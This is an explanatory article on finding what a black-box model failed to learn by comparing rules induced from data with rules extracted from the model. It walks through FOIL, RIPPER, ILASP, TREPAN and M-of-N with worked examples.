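# Finding what a black-box model failed to learn by comparing extracted rules with rules induced from data

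## Rules, black boxes and the idea of comparing two rule sets

A rule learner is a program that reads a table of cases and produces rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this conclusion". People usually run one on labelled data, such as patient records that note who fell ill. If a trained model's predictions replace the labels, the same program produces rules that describe the model. Where the two sets of rules differ, the model may have missed something in the data. Unlike a test score, this comparison describes the difference in sentences that a doctor or a loan officer can read.

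The method belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning systems understandable to people. The field has many tools for the second run. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025) counted 132 published methods for extracting rules and similar readable structures from trained models.

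### Black boxes

A neural network stores what it has learned as weights, numbers that scale the signals passing between simple computing units. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) point out in *Symbols and Neurons* that deep networks have millions of weights, and sometimes trillions. Typically no single weight stands for smoking or for high risk, so a person could print out the whole network and still not know which patients it will flag.

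A black box is a trained model that stores its knowledge as numbers rather than readable statements. Ciatto and colleagues use the term for systems that do not represent their knowledge in symbols. They count a representation as symbolic only if it has a set of symbols, a grammar that lets them combine without limit, and a meaning for every symbol and every permitted combination. Logical formulas meet these conditions, but the arrays of numbers inside a neural network do not, because their size is fixed and a single entry usually means nothing apart from its neighbours. Such models are therefore called "sub-symbolic", and they remain black boxes even when an engineer can see every weight.

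Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, instead call a predictor a black box when people cannot understand the reasoning behind it. This definition covers mostly the same models. Random forests are an awkward case because each decision tree is a readable sequence of tests, but many trees contribute to every prediction. Obregon (2026), in *RCProb*, treats such ensembles as black boxes for the practical reason that so many trees are hard to inspect.

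### Rules with and without variables

Stan and colleagues give a toy example of the simpler kind of rule:

`IF age > 60 AND smoker = yes THEN risk = high`

The part before THEN is the rule's body, or antecedent, and the part after it is the head, or consequent. The rule is propositional because each condition is a true-or-false statement about the case. Ciatto and colleagues note that a comparison such as "Age > 60" also reduces to a proposition, since it is either true or false for any given patient. Most extraction methods only join conditions with "and", but rules can also use "or" and "not", or apply when any *m* of *n* conditions hold.

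A propositional rule looks at one row of a table. Some regularities concern how several things stand to one another, and for those a rule needs variables. Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining*, use an example about languages, which in the notation of the logic language Datalog looks like this:

`speaks(X, Y) :- birthCountry(X, Z), officialLang(Z, Y).`

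The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so the rule means that person X speaks language Y if X was born in some country Z and Y is an official language of Z. If X is Emmanuel Macron, Z is France and Y is French, the body becomes two facts from which we can infer that Macron speaks French. The shared variable Z links the birthplace to the language. A propositional learner would need a separate rule for each country.

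Datalog is a deliberately limited language. *RuDaS* (2019), a work on test data for rule learners, states that every variable in a rule's head must also occur in its body. A rule therefore cannot conclude merely that somebody speaks *some* language. Datalog also forbids function symbols, which would let terms nest inside other terms. Ciatto and colleagues explain that, in general, a richer logic can express more but is harder for a computer to reason in.

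Both example rules have exceptions. Plenty of smokers over sixty are in good health, and some people born in one country grow up in another. A rule therefore needs numbers with it.

### Four measures on ten patients

The table below lists ten invented patients. "True risk" is the label and "Model" is the output of a black box. Suppose a rule learner run on the true labels returned Rule A, "if age > 60 and smoker, then high", and the same learner run on the model's outputs returned Rule B, "if age > 70, then high". Patients a rule does not cover get the default answer, "low".

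| Patient | Age | Smoker | True risk | Model | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | yes | high | high | high | high |
| 2 | 71 | yes | high | high | high | high |
| 3 | 62 | yes | high | high | high | low |
| 4 | 66 | yes | high | low | high | low |
| 5 | 68 | yes | low | low | high | low |
| 6 | 78 | no | low | high | low | high |
| 7 | 73 | no | high | high | low | high |
| 8 | 64 | no | low | low | low | low |
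| 9 | 45 | yes | low | low | low | low |
| 10 | 38 | no | low | low | low | low |

*Coverage* is the set of cases that satisfy a rule's conditions, or the size of that set. Rule A covers patients 1 to 5, so its coverage is five. Obregon divides by the total number of cases, which would give 0.5. Coverage depends only on the conditions, so it is the same whichever column supplies the conclusions.

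*Confidence* is the share of covered cases for which the rule's conclusion is true:

confidence = (covered cases with the rule's conclusion) / (all covered cases)

Four of the five patients covered by Rule A really are at high risk, which gives 80%. The literature also calls this number precision, or rule accuracy. The model outputs "high" for only three of the five, so it follows Rule A 60% of the time. Patients 4 and 5 are violations, cases where the model's output contradicts a rule that covers them. Only the violation on patient 4 is a model error. The model is right about patient 5, who is an exception to the rule.

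*Accuracy* is the share of cases on which a model or a rule set agrees with the true labels. The model and Rule A with its default each classify eight of the ten patients correctly, but they disagree about patients 4, 5, 6 and 7, so equal accuracy doesn't imply the same predictions.

*Fidelity* is the share of cases on which extracted rules agree with the model they came from. Guidotti and colleagues point out that it is calculated in the same way as accuracy, but with the black box's predictions in place of the true values. Rule B has an accuracy of 70%. Its fidelity is 90%, because it agrees with the model on nine of the ten patients, all except patient 3.

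The purpose of the rules determines which of these last two numbers matters. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) draws on an older distinction between rules that explain a model, which are judged by fidelity, and rules meant to replace it as a predictor, which are judged mainly by accuracy on new cases. Fidelity has to come first when the goal is to find out what a model missed. Rule B reproduces the model's mistake of putting patient 6 at high risk. If the extraction method corrected that mistake, the rules would score better on accuracy but would hide the error the auditor is looking for.

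Ten patients are far too few. Rule A covers five cases, so one changed label moves its confidence by twenty percentage points. Obregon warns that rules based on little data easily reach extreme proportions, and that a search which keeps the best-looking rules will tend to favour those that scored well by chance.

### Learning from labels and learning from outputs

The first run of the rule learner uses pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a case and *y* is its true label. The second uses pairs (*x*, *b*(*x*)), where *b*(*x*) is the black box's output for *x*. Both runs can use the same algorithm, but the first approximates whatever relation links patients to their outcomes in the records, while the second approximates *b*, an existing function that may be wrong in many ways.

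The two runs also differ in how many examples they can use. Somebody has to collect true labels, and an invented patient has no true label to collect. A model returns an output for any input in the right format, including an invented one, so the second run has a potentially unlimited supply of examples if the investigator can query the model at will. Guidotti and colleagues note that an investigator may instead have only a fixed file of past decisions, in which case the supply of model outputs is as limited as the supply of labels.

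In *Neuro-symbolic Computation for XAI*, Pisano, Ciatto and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing the results of the two runs. Induction on the raw data gives what they call the reference theory, or reference rules. Induction on the black box's outputs gives the explanation theory, or extracted rules. They argue that if the induction process is sound, discrepancies between the two could reveal rules that the model has not correctly learned, and an engineer could then enforce a missing rule by constraining the model. But a discrepancy is any difference between the two rule sets, whatever its cause, and only some discrepancies are gaps, meaning differences that arise because the model does not behave as a reference rule requires. Pisano and colleagues tried the scheme on a single small dataset of congressional votes, and they do not promise that it will find every gap. A rule learner weaker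 than the black box cannot detect all of its errors, and one that was just as strong would make the black box unnecessary.

In the table, Rule A includes a smoking condition and Rule B does not. The violation count supports treating this discrepancy as a gap in what the model learned, since the model follows Rule A on only three of the five patients the rule covers. If the model had followed it on all five, the condition's absence from Rule B would have been an error in the extraction rather than a gap in the model.

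### Data, model and world

A rule such as "smokers over sixty are at high risk" can describe patterns in the records, the model's behavior, or patients themselves. The first run of the rule learner produces rules about the data, and the second produces rules about the model. Neither run alone establishes anything about patients in general, but people often confuse the three.

The best-known example, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk ones and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached 0.86 on a ranking score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. Other models in the project consisted of readable rules,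 and according to one of those rules, a history of asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying.

The rule described the data correctly. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the rule was dangerous as a guide to whom a hospital can safely send home, because asthmatics without that care are at much higher risk. The researchers dropped the neural networks and used logistic regression instead. The regression had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

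The reasoning at the time was that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". That is probably right, but it is an inference about the networks from the data, and the account describes no test of it. One way to check would have been to run the rule learner again on the networks' outputs. The result would have needed careful interpretation, because a network that had failed to learn the asthma rule would have shown a gap between the two rule sets but would have been safer for deciding whom to admit.

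The rules induced from data may also leave out patterns that the network learned, so a pattern's absence from the rules doesn't show that the network missed it. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that a newer transparent model, trained on the same pneumonia data, also showed lower risk for patients with chest pain or heart disease. Caruana believes that the old neural network had learned both patterns, although the 1990s rule learner had found no rules about either.

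Researchers make the opposite error, treating findings about the model as findings about the data, at least as readily. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 studies that used SHAP or LIME, two popular tools that score how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. About 42.5% of the studies read those scores as evidence about the data itself. SHAP and LIME do not extract rules, but anyone with a list of extracted rules can make the same error. On simulated data, where the true relationships were known, Wang and colleagues found that high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for the explanations to match those relationships, partly because equally accurate models can rely on different inputs, much as the model and Rule A do above. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) recommends studying the process that generated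 the data before studying the black box, so that disparities between the two can be seen, but it does not treat an explanation of the data as ground truth for an explanation of the model.

Data can also misrepresent the world when records are incomplete. The small set of facts that Ławrynowicz and colleagues use for their language examples includes no language for Angela Merkel. If a learner treats every absent fact as false, it counts Merkel as a counterexample and gives a language rule a confidence of two out of three. If it skips people with no recorded language, it gives the same rule two out of two. Skipping them is often more sensible, but it assumes that anyone with one recorded language has all their languages recorded. Macron's only recorded language is French, so a rule that correctly predicts he speaks English would lose confidence under this approach.

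## Inducing reference rules from data

A table with thirty yes-or-no columns allows about 200 trillion different rule bodies, because a rule can require each column to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. No learner tries them all, and most build a rule one condition at a time, adding whichever condition looks best at each step. The details of that search largely determine which rules end up in the reference set.

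### Growing rules in FOIL

*Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (Quinlan, 1990) introduced the rule learner FOIL. Many later programs share its basic loop, called sequential covering or separate-and-conquer. FOIL takes one conclusion at a time, such as "high risk", and divides the cases into positives, for which the conclusion is true, and negatives, for which it is false. It finds a rule that covers some positives and, if possible, no negatives. Then it sets aside the cases that rule covers and looks for another rule among the rest, repeating until no positives are left.

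To grow a single rule, FOIL starts with an empty body, which covers every case, and adds conditions until the rule covers no negatives. A good condition removes negatives and keeps positives. FOIL measures this with a formula from information theory. If a rule covers *p* positives and *n* negatives, then

I = −log₂(p / (p + n))

is the number of bits it takes to signal that a covered case is positive. It is 0 when every covered case is positive, 1 when half of them are, and larger when positives are rarer. The gain from a new condition is

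gain = (positives kept) × (I before − I after)

Suppose a rule covers 50 positives and 50 negatives, so that I is 1. Adding a condition leaves 40 positives and 10 negatives, so I falls to −log₂(0.8), or about 0.322, and the gain is 40 × (1 − 0.322), or about 27.1. Another condition that leaves 5 positives and no negatives would give a perfect rule, but its gain is only 5 × 1 = 5. FOIL therefore selects the condition with more coverage, then adds further conditions to exclude the ten remaining negatives.

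The same formula works for rules with variables. One of Quinlan's examples is a small network of nodes, in which FOIL has to learn when one node can reach another. Partway through a rule, 18 positives and 54 negatives remain, so I is 2. Two candidate conditions would each remove all the negatives, but one keeps ten positives and the other keeps six, for gains of 20 and 12. FOIL takes the first and ends up with a rule that refers to itself:

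`can-reach(X, Y) :- linked-to(X, Z), can-reach(Z, Y).`

This rule is true of any network, whereas the rejected one would have described only two-step paths.

FOIL never revisits a choice, and Quinlan calls this greedy search the system's "most glaring weakness". In one constructed case, three candidate conditions tie for first place, but only one leads to an acceptable rule. If FOIL picks either of the others, it finds no rule, although a correct one exists.

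Small samples can also mislead rule induction. On the ten invented patients from the earlier table, a version of FOIL that can set age limits starts with "over 70" because its gain (1.75) is slightly higher than that of "smoker" (1.66) or "over 60" (1.61). It then adds "at most 74" to exclude the one healthy patient the rule still covered, aged 78. Its next rule picks out smokers aged 62 to 66. Both rules fit the ten patients perfectly but make no medical sense, and FOIL never finds Rule A, "over 60 and smoker".

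Quinlan guards against such rules by limiting their length. A rule should not take more bits to write down than a list of the positives it covers. For *p* positives in a training set of *T* cases, the list takes log₂(T) bits plus log₂ of the number of ways to choose *p* cases from *T*. With 100 cases, listing two positives takes about 19 bits and listing three takes about 24. If each condition takes 8 bits, a three-condition rule takes a little over 21, because a few bits are subtracted to reflect that the order of the conditions doesn't matter. So a rule of that length has to cover at least three positives. If FOIL reaches the limit while the rule still covers some negatives, it keeps the rule only if at least 85% of the cases the rule covers are positives.

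Induced rules can be accurate even when they are imperfect. Quinlan had FOIL learn which chess positions with two kings and a rook are illegal, using a vocabulary that allows no simple exact definition. The rules it learned from 100 positions classified 92.5% of unseen positions correctly, and those it learned from 1,000 positions classified 99.4% correctly.

### Pruning in IREP and RIPPER

Another way to deal with noise is to let a rule grow too specific and then prune it using cases that were not used to grow it. Early pruning methods grew a whole rule set before pruning it. Fürnkranz objected that they waste time learning an overfitted description and then discarding much of it. Fürnkranz and Gerhard Widmer designed IREP (incremental reduced error pruning), which prunes each rule as soon as it has grown.

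Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, reimplemented IREP and then improved it. In Cohen's version, IREP randomly puts two thirds of the uncovered cases in a growing set and one third in a pruning set. It grows a rule on the first set, using FOIL's gain, until the rule covers no negatives there. On the second set it tries deleting the last condition, the last two, and so on, and keeps the version with the highest value of

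(p + (N − n)) / (P + N)

where *P* and *N* count the positives and negatives in the pruning set, and *p* and *n* count those the rule covers. If the pruned rule is wrong on more than half of the pruning cases it covers, IREP throws it away and stops. Otherwise it adds the rule, removes the covered cases and starts again with a fresh random split.

For a fixed pruning set, this formula depends only on *p* − *n*, so a rule that covers 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives scores higher than one that covers 1,000 positives and a single negative, 1,000 to 999. Cohen found that IREP could therefore miss a regularity no matter how much data it had. On a noise-free artificial concept, "a and b, or a and c, or a and d and e", its error stayed at 9.5% whether it was trained on 100 examples or 100,000.

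Cohen's improved program, RIPPER, scores a pruned rule by (p − n)/(p + n) instead. The two rules above then score 0.33 and 0.998, so RIPPER picks the better one. RIPPER also replaces the 50% stopping test, because a rule that covers only a few pruning cases can fail it by bad luck and end the search early. After adding each rule, RIPPER counts the bits needed to write down the rules and their exceptions, and it stops when this total is more than 64 bits above the lowest total so far. Finally, it revisits the rules one by one. For each, it grows a replacement from scratch and a revision of the existing rule, then keeps whichever of the original, the replacement and the revision gives the shortest total description.

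With two rounds of this last step, RIPPER matched or improved on the error rate of C4.5rules, an established learner that derives rules from decision trees, on 22 of 37 benchmark problems. RIPPER was also far faster on large, noisy data. It processed 500,000 examples of one artificial problem in 61 minutes of computing time, while Cohen extrapolated that C4.5rules would need about 79 years.

### Inductive logic programming

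FOIL is an inductive logic programming (ILP) method. ILP learners take positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, meaning facts and rules that the learner may use but doesn't have to learn. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard conditions. The background knowledge must not contradict the negative examples, and it must not already imply the positive ones, or there would be nothing to learn. The learned rules, called the hypothesis, must imply every positive example when combined with the background knowledge, while remaining consistent with the negative ones.

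Their example is a family in which the background knowledge lists who is whose mother or father. Seven pairs of people are positive examples of "grandparent", and eight other pairs are negative. If the learner can use only "mother" and "father", it needs four rules, one for each combination, such as

`grandparent(X, Y) :- mother(X, Z), father(Z, Y).`

Three of the four rules cover two pairs each, and the mother's-mother rule covers one. If the background knowledge also defines "parent", one rule covers all seven pairs. A learner that requires every rule to cover at least two examples would therefore miss the mother's-mother pair unless "parent" is defined.

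Some ILP systems, such as FOIL, start from the most general rule and specialize it, while others start from particular examples and generalize. *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) describes another approach. The user writes a "mode bias", which specifies the predicates that may appear in a rule's head and body and how they may combine. This determines a finite set of possible rules, the rule space, and ILASP looks for the shortest program made of those rules that covers the examples. Its programs are answer set programs, which can have several alternative solutions, called answer sets.

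One of their examples involves three coins and two observations. The first coin lands heads both times, and the other two land heads once and tails once. ILASP learns two general rules under which every coin lands either heads or tails, so its program allows the first coin to land tails, although it never did. ILASP learns these rules because they are shorter than any program that treats the first coin separately. If the user adds a negative example to rule out tails for the first coin, ILASP adds the fact that this coin lands heads. A rule forbidding tails for that coin would also work, but this mode bias doesn't permit it.

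### Paying for exceptions

The strict ILP conditions make no allowance for mislabelled cases. A single wrong label can force the learner to add a useless rule, or leave it with no solution at all. ILASP deals with this by giving each example a penalty, and it searches for the program that minimizes

(length of the program) + (penalties of the examples it fails to cover)

where length is the number of literals, roughly the number of statements in the rules, heads included.

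In the grandparent example, the rules ILASP learns depend on the penalty. Suppose the rule space contains only the four mother-and-father rules, which have three literals each. At a penalty of 2 per example, a rule that covers two pairs adds 3 to the program's length and saves 4 in penalties, so ILASP keeps it. The mother's-mother rule also adds 3 but saves only 2, so ILASP leaves it out and treats that pair as noise. At a penalty of 1, every rule adds more than it saves, so the best program is empty. But if "parent" is available, a single rule covers seven pairs, so it adds 3 and saves 7 even at the lower penalty.

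Penalties can also protect rare cases. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018) recommends heavier penalties for negative examples when positives far outnumber them, since the learner would otherwise probably treat all the negatives as noise. The learner must cover any example that has an infinite penalty. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses ILASP with infinite penalties for examples known to be correct and finite penalties for examples the learner may leave uncovered to get a simpler hypothesis.

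ILASP scales poorly. Law and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that none of its versions coped with large rule spaces, and images and text produce very large ones.

### Images and text

A rule needs conditions that a person can understand. A table of patients already has features that can be used in such conditions, but a photograph is a grid of brightness values and a film review is a string of characters, so someone has to choose features for them before the learner can start.

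Nössig, Hell and Moser (2022) tried this on several large datasets, including the well-known MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They turned each 28 × 28 image into 784 black-or-white pixels, so a rule for "zero" lists certain pixels that must be black and others that must be white. They didn't learn rules on a neural network's internal features because people can't interpret conditions on those features, though they expected such rules to be almost as accurate as the network itself. They used compact machine-made features only to sort the training images into groups.

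Sorting the positive examples into groups makes learning easier because each group needs simpler rules than the whole set. For the digit zero, one group might contain upright zeros, another round zeros and another slanted zeros. The learner handles each group separately, so it can process them in parallel. Nössig and colleagues found that allowing more than 20 rules per group barely changed the results, so they capped each group at 20. They used at most five groups, which allows up to 100 rules for each digit.

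They also tested the method on hundreds of thousands of dental bills from a German insurer. The task was to identify the type of service billed on each line. The table gives accuracy and running time with and without the grouping.

| Data | Learner | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, grouped | Time, plain | Time, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FOIL | 94.3% | 94.3% | 33 min | 5 min |
| MNIST | IREP | 87.6% | 88.6% | 37 min | 25 min |
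| MNIST | RIPPER | 91.7% | 91.6% | 2.3 h | 46 min |
| Dental bills | FOIL | 80.9% | 80.2% | 66 h | 1.5 h |
| Dental bills | IREP | 84.3% | 81.6% | 1 h | 48 min |
| Dental bills | RIPPER | 86.0% | 85.9% | 18.5 h | 5 h |

FOIL, the oldest of the three, did best on black-and-white pixels. RIPPER did best on the bills, where it could use conditions such as "cost above a certain value" while FOIL could only test for exact values.

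Grouping barely lowered RIPPER's overall accuracy on the bills, but its precision, averaged over the types of service, fell from 76.9% to 63.1%. Nössig and colleagues attribute the low averages on this dataset to poor results on two very small classes. Such classes barely affect overall accuracy, so a reference rule set can look sound yet be of little use for the rare kinds of bill.

Black-box models were still more accurate than the rules. Neural networks and boosted trees reached 91% on the bills, and the best published models exceed 99% on MNIST. The difference was much larger on film reviews, where the rule learners were given only whether each of the 1,000 most common words occurred in a review. The best rules classified 76.1% of the reviews correctly, against about 97% for the best black box. This input omits word order, so "not good, just long" and "good, not just long" look identical,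 and the rules can't express what a black box may have learned about negation.

The accuracy figures also include predictions for digit images that no rule fits, where the program picks the digit whose rules come closest to fitting. This is sensible for a classifier, but anyone who wants reference rules should measure the confidence and coverage of each rule separately.

More expressive ILP systems performed poorly at this size. Nössig and colleagues tested them on the toy task of learning that the first and last pixels of an image must be black. ILASP succeeded only on images of up to five pixels, and the newer Popper only on images of fewer than 100 pixels. The older Progol solved the toy task at full size but overfitted the real digits. On images shrunk to 7 × 7, it took more than 200 hours to learn to recognize zeros, and its output included hundreds of memorized examples. An investigator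 with image-sized data may therefore have to use simple conjunctions instead.

### Rules from raw sequences

Rules are harder to learn from a recording such as a heartbeat trace than from a review, because a recording has no obvious equivalent of words. One solution is to train a separate network to label the parts of the signal and then learn rules about the labels, but that requires people to supply labels for the parts. Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, call this "explicit label leakage" and avoid it with NeurRL, a system that needs only the class of each whole sequence.

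It cuts a sequence into short overlapping pieces and compresses each piece into a few numbers with a small neural network. It then groups the compressed pieces into clusters of similar shape, called "patterns". The sequence is also divided into regions, so a condition takes the form "pattern 2 occurs in region 1". A final network has layers that imitate "and" and "or", and its larger weights show which conditions belong together in a rule. All the parts train together, so errors in the rules can change the clusters.

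On 13 standard time-series datasets, the rules had a mean accuracy of 84.2%, compared with 89.1% for the network they came from. Turning weights into readable rules therefore lost about five percentage points on average, though the loss was 14 points on one dataset of lightning signals. One of the rules for heartbeat data puts a trace in the positive class if the signal falls between time points 15 and 25 and then rises between points 30 and 40. Its precision is 83%, and it covers 89% of the positives. Gao and colleagues score candidate rules on the test data and keep the precise ones, so the figures for the rules are probably somewhat too high.

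NeurRL's patterns have numbers instead of names, so a person who learns that "pattern 0" matters has to look at the highlighted pieces to see that it means "decreasing". The numbering is arbitrary and the clusters depend on the labels, so a second run on a black box's outputs could produce a different set of patterns. To compare the two rule sets, an investigator would have to fix the patterns beforehand and give up the joint training that distinguishes NeurRL.

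### What can appear among the reference rules

A learned rule describes a regularity in the sample. To check whether it holds beyond the sample, researchers usually test it on cases the learner has not seen. Quinlan calls this "the acid test" and applied it to only two of FOIL's six tasks. One was a problem about family relations that Geoffrey Hinton had earlier given to a neural network. FOIL got 78 of 80 held-out questions right over twenty trials, and the network got 7 of 8 right over two trials. However, held-out cases from the same source share the sample's peculiarities, so the asthma rule from the pneumonia records would have passed such a test easily.

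The sample also has to contain the cases that make a condition necessary. Given two arches and two structures that are not quite arches, FOIL learned that an arch has two blocks side by side, not touching, with the left one supporting a third. The rule did not require the right-hand block to support anything, because no structure in the sample failed to be an arch for that reason alone. A black box that required both supports would be correct but would disagree with this reference rule.

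Rule learners also reject rules that cover too few cases. In a set of ten toy trains, FOIL found a rule for three of the five that were heading west, but its length limit ruled out a second rule for the other two. In the card game Eleusis, where players guess a secret rule from the cards played, it found half of the dealer's rule and needed two more cards to find the rest. Modern software sets similar limits by default. Weka's *JRip*, a widely used version of RIPPER, requires the cases within a split to have a total weight of at least two, which means at least two cases if all count equally.

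How much noise a program tolerates determines the lowest confidence it will accept in a rule. FOIL requires 85%, so it would reject Rule A from the ten patients, which has a confidence of 80%. IREP would accept a rule that was right 80% of the time on its pruning cases. Whether "smokers over sixty are at high risk" appears in the reference rules can therefore depend on which program is used. With IREP or RIPPER, it can also depend on the random split, since learned rule sets are often unstable.

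The rule language cannot express some regularities. In another game of Eleusis, the dealer's rule forbade placing a male card next to a female one. The features given to FOIL did not record the sex of a card, so it instead learned a rule about odd numbers that failed to explain one of the cards. Numerical columns have the same limitation, since a learner can only use the thresholds it is allowed to consider, whether it searches for them or takes them from quantiles of the data.

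Another restriction of Cohen's RIPPER is that it learns no rules for the most common class. It learns rules for the rarest class first, then for the next rarest, and makes the most common class the default for everything left over. If most patients are at low risk, RIPPER returns no rules about low risk, however many healthy young non-smokers the records contain.

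## Extracting rules from a trained model

The learners described above can run unchanged on a model's outputs. Anyone with the model's file can also try to extract rules from its weights.

*Pedagogical* extraction uses only the model's inputs and outputs. *Decompositional* extraction also uses its weights, or its activations, the numbers that a network's units pass to one another as they process a case. The terms come from a 1995 survey by Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle.

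*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives a toy network small enough to work through both ways by hand. It has five true-or-false inputs, x1 to x5, connected to one output unit with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The unit outputs "yes" if the weights of the true inputs add up to more than 9.

A pedagogical method could try all 32 combinations of inputs, find the eight that produce "yes", and pass the table to a rule learner. A decompositional method would start from the weights. If x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false, the total is at least 10, because x3 can only add to it and x4 has no effect. That gives one rule, and the same reasoning gives two more:

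`y :- x1, x2, not x5.`
`y :- x1, x3, not x5.`
`y :- x1, x2, x3.`

Together they cover all eight combinations. They also fit into a single *m*-of-*n* rule, "x1, and at least two of x2, x3 and not-x5".

Real networks are too big to examine exhaustively. Thirty yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations, so a pedagogical method needs a way to select which ones to try. A decompositional method needs a way to identify which of several thousand weights can be ignored.

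### TREPAN

Craven's method, TREPAN, is pedagogical and produces a decision tree. Each path from the root to a leaf is a rule, with the tests along the path as its body and the class at the leaf as its head.

TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training cases with the network's outputs. It then grows the tree one test at a time, always expanding the most promising leaf. A test can be a single condition or an *m*-of-*n* combination. So far this is ordinary tree learning, which runs short of data as the tree gets deeper. In the table of ten patients, for example, only patients 1 and 2 are smokers over seventy, so any further test on that branch would be based on only two cases.

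TREPAN generates extra cases when too few training cases reach a branch. Craven set a minimum of 10,000 cases for every decision. If only two smokers over seventy reached a branch, TREPAN would generate 9,998 more, get the network's output for each, and choose the next test from the full 10,000. In Craven's experiments, it stopped at 31 tests.

To invent a case, TREPAN draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, within the limits set by the path. An *m*-of-*n* test makes this slightly harder. In one of Craven's examples, x1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and x2 is true half the time. To reach a certain leaf, a case needs x1 above 0.4 and either x1 below 0.6 or x2 true. When x1 is above 0.4, the chance that it is also below 0.6 is 1/3, and the chance that x2 is true is 1/2. TREPAN picks one of these two conditions to satisfy, with probabilities in the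 same proportion (2/5 and 3/5), and then draws the remaining values at random.

Craven compared TREPAN's trees with trees that two standard programs, C4.5 and an improved version of ID2-of-3, learned from the true labels. Like TREPAN, ID2-of-3 uses *m*-of-*n* tests. All figures are percentages on held-out cases.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3+ accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
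|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 83.2 | 96.0 |
| Word stress | 87.2 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 83.9 | 91.0 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 89.3 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 96.8 |

On five of the six tasks, the tree extracted from the network was more accurate than both trees learned from the data. Craven deliberately chose tasks on which networks do better than trees, so this isn't evidence about tasks in general. On the heart data, which cover only 303 patients, the extracted tree predicted the true diagnoses better than either tree learned from those diagnoses. If the trees differ there, the tree learned from the data may well be the one that is missing something.

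Fidelity was lowest on promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene, and larger trees barely improved it. Craven suspects the tree format is the obstacle, because the networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 features and a tree needs very many tests to express that. On word stress, fidelity kept rising as the trees grew, so the limit of 31 tests kept the trees readable but left out part of what the network does.

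### What querying adds

An invented case can combine features that no record combines. For example, the ten-patient table contains no smoker over seventy-five. A learner that has only the labels has no evidence about such patients, but the model will still return an output for one, and the extracted rules can describe that output. Some extracted rules may therefore have no counterpart among the reference rules simply because the data contain no cases of the kind they cover.

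Craven measured the value of the invented cases by running TREPAN without them. Fidelity fell on heart disease, word stress and promoters, and barely changed on protein-coding DNA and congressional votes. On telephone faults it rose from 89.3% to over 95%. The features in that dataset depend heavily on one another, but TREPAN draws each one separately, so it invented cases with combinations of values that don't occur.

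Drawing the invented cases uniformly from the whole range of possible inputs was worse still on telephone faults, and it also lowered fidelity on heart disease and word stress. Craven measured fidelity on real held-out cases, and uniform sampling devotes much of the tree to regions where real cases are rare. It would suit someone who wants equal fidelity everywhere, including on inputs that were rare in the model's training data.

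Querying the model with real, unlabeled cases avoids impossible combinations of feature values. Craven points out that molecular biology has large amounts of uncharacterized DNA sequence. These sequences can't be used to learn reference rules, which require true labels, but they work well as queries.

### M-of-N

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, read rules from the weights of a network that already has a readable structure. Their program KBANN turns a set of textbook rules into a network in which most units stand for a conclusion in the rules, and ordinary training then corrects the weights. The extraction method, M-of-N, assumes that training roughly preserves each unit's meaning and that every unit is always close to fully on (1) or off (0).

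Under those assumptions, each unit can be written as a rule. It switches on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than a threshold, called the bias. The obvious way to extract the rules is to search for every set of inputs sufficient to exceed that threshold. Towell and Shavlik tried this and got about 300 rules per network, many of them repetitive. They noticed that the repetitive rules often amounted to "any *m* of these *n* inputs", so they designed a method that looks for that pattern directly.

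Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* gives the example of a unit Z with seven inputs and a bias of 10.9. The links from A, C and F have weights close to 6, and those from B, D, E and G have weights close to 1.

1. Group links with similar weights, which gives {A, C, F} and {B, D, E, G}.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average, 6.1 for the large group and 1.1 for the small one.
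3. Remove groups that can't affect the result. The four small links add up to 4.4 at most. With one large input on, the total is at most 10.5, which is too low. With two large inputs on, it is already 12.2. The small links never make a difference, so they go.
4. Retrain the biases with the weights held fixed, to repair any damage from the earlier steps. In this example there is none.
5. Write down what remains: Z is on if 6.1 × (number of true inputs among A, C and F) > 10.9.
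6. Simplify this to "if 2 of {A, C, F} then Z".

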